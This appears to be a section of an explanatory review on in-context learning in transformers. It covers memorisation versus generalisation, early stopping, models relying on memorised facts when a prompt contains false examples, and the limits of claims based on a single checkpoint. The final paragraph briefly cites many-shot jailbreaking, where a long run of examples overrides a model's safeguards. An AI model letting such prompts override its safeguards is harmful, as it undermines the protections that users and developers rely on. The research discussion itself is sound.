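When there is no formula for the generalising predictor, or the exact Bayesian calculation takes too much computation, a substitute is needed. Panwar and colleagues faced the second problem and used a transformer trained on the full distribution of function families. In place of a formula for the memorising predictor, one can check, as Park and colleagues did, whether a model's answers on new tasks are biased towards the training tasks. Both methods require control over the training tasks or a list of them. A developer who has trained a language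 model on web text has neither, and can only measure accuracy on tasks that are very unlikely to be in the text, such as invented codes.

### When to stop training

The simplest way to keep generalisation is early stopping, which means using the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out tasks even though the training loss was still falling. One cannot recognise the lowest point until the loss has risen again, so in practice this means training past it and going back to a saved checkpoint. Singh and colleagues suggest that it may be worth stopping some models before they have used up their computing budget, but that developers would have to decide this case by case. (Regularisation and the other remedies may make stopping unnecessary, at their own cost.)

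Turnbull and Simon point to a parallel in image generators, where Bonnaire and colleagues used a random-feature model to show that early stopping can prevent memorisation. Gibson and colleagues add that when memorisation begins in such generators depends on the size of the dataset.

Early stopping reduces accuracy on the training tasks by an amount that depends on the length of the prompt. In eight dimensions with $\sigma^2=0.25$, the squared error of ridge regression after four examples is still a little over half of the error from always guessing zero. By then, dMMSE with 64 training tasks has usually identified the right one. After 15 examples, ridge regression's error is down to about 4% of the error from guessing zero, so early stopping sacrifices much less accuracy. In the character task, the model answers every training prompt correctly even if training stops early, but it then gives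 fewer correct labels when the prompt does not contain the answer.

Whether memorising reduces error overall depends on how often new tasks come up. Suppose familiar prompts come from the training task $w=1$ and new ones from $w=0.4$, with noiseless examples at $x=1$ as before. With one example, ridge regression has a squared error of 0.04 on the familiar task and 0.006 on the new one, while dMMSE has almost none on the familiar task and 0.27 on the new one. Ridge regression then has the lower average error if more than about 13% of prompts are new. With ten examples, its average error is lower even if only one prompt in 600 is new. A memorising model is therefore the better choice when no new tasks will appear, especially with short prompts, but even a small share of new tasks can reverse this.

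Memorising can also help when the prompt is wrong. Turnbull and Simon remark that an ideal model would rely on memorised facts if given false information, though they do not test this. Suppose the true task is $w=1$ and the prompt has three examples at $x=1$, one with its output changed from 1 to $-1$. By the regression formulas, ridge regression's estimate drops to 0.31, while dMMSE still gives 0.999. If two of the three outputs are false, dMMSE gives $-0.999$, which is worse than ridge regression's $-0.31$. dMMSE still uses the prompt to choose among its stored tasks, so it resists false examples only while true ones outweigh them.

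For language models, this means that following the prompt more often is not always better. Goyal and colleagues measured how often models followed a prompt that contradicted what they had learned, and treated a decline as a failure. That is reasonable if a user supplies an updated staff directory, but not if the user pastes in an article with a wrong date. A developer needs to test new tasks with correct examples separately from familiar facts with false statements in the prompt, because the best checkpoint for one may not be the best for the other.

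A large model also has many abilities, which may not all peak together. In Carroll and colleagues' regression runs, the model trained on 128 tasks peaked much later than the one trained on 16. If a language model's training text contains some kinds of task in few versions and others in many, there may be no single stopping point that suits them all. This extrapolates from separate small models, and nobody has tested it in one large model.

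### What a single checkpoint can establish

Statements such as "transformers do ridge regression in context" leave out the conditions under which they hold. In the experiments of Panwar and colleagues, models trained on a million tasks still did ridge regression at the end of training, those trained on 128 to 2,048 tasks did it only for a time, and those trained on four tasks never did.

In-context learning also depends on model size. Panwar and colleagues cite two studies in which transformers with one or a few layers behaved like gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, improving an estimate in small steps instead of computing the best answer directly. One of these studies found that larger transformers came closer to the Bayes-optimal answer. A researcher who had studied only the small models could have concluded that in-context learning is gradient descent.

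Park and colleagues found several more such conditions in their Markov chain models:

- With an embedding four times as long, a model needed about 1,024 training chains before it learned to generalise from pairs, 16 times as many as before.
- With two symbols instead of ten, memorising won even with 2,048 chains.
- With a learned representation of position and 128 chains, the model relied on a cruder form of memorising, based on single symbols, long before it generalised from pairs.

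The first result conflicts with earlier work by Kirsch and colleagues, who reported that widening a network helps it learn to handle new tasks. Park and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms, and that researchers should not assume a finding about it is universal without showing that it is. They add that general claims may not be feasible.

The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues fits regression, classification and urn tasks, but its three constants must be refitted for each configuration. The numbers may not carry over from one model to another, but the way they depend on training time and the number of tasks might. A claim about how a model learns in context should at least state the number of training tasks, model size, training length and prompt length. Near a boundary, it should also cover several random starting points, since identical networks trained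 on 94 chains ended up with different algorithms.

Studies of circuits need the same caution, because there is no general rule about which component to watch. The change was in layer 2 of Gibson and colleagues' networks but in layer 1 of the small character-labelling network from 2025, so someone who watched only the other layer would have missed the reversion.

An induction head found at one checkpoint is therefore good evidence about that checkpoint only. Gibson and colleagues measured where each layer directed its attention throughout training, which is an easier way to check whether a circuit is still in use than tracing the whole circuit again each time. Heads can also change roles without any reversion. Some induction heads in Pythia did so while accuracy was rising, so a label given to a head early in training could be wrong by the end.

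Tests of behaviour have a similar limit. Carroll and colleagues caution that their transformers may not match ridge regression or dMMSE on every input, even where they match on the prompts tested. They propose examining the networks' internal workings to find out what solutions the models use. They connect this to safety, since a network's internal structure determines how it behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

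### Models with fixed weights

The reversion is a change in the model's weights, and answering prompts does not change the weights, so a finished model does not gradually lose its in-context learning as people use it. A model that passes a test on new tasks today will pass the same test after a billion prompts, apart from any randomness in how it produces its answers. Developers need to repeat the test when they train the model further, fine-tune it or replace it with a new version.

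A fixed model can still behave differently as a single prompt gets longer. The memorising predictor, for example, assigns more probability to the wrong task as examples accumulate. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that their account of training might also explain some sudden changes of behaviour within a prompt. They cite many-shot jailbreaking as one example, in which a long series of examples overrides a model's safeguards. They have not tested the idea, and such a change would last only while the examples remained in the prompt.
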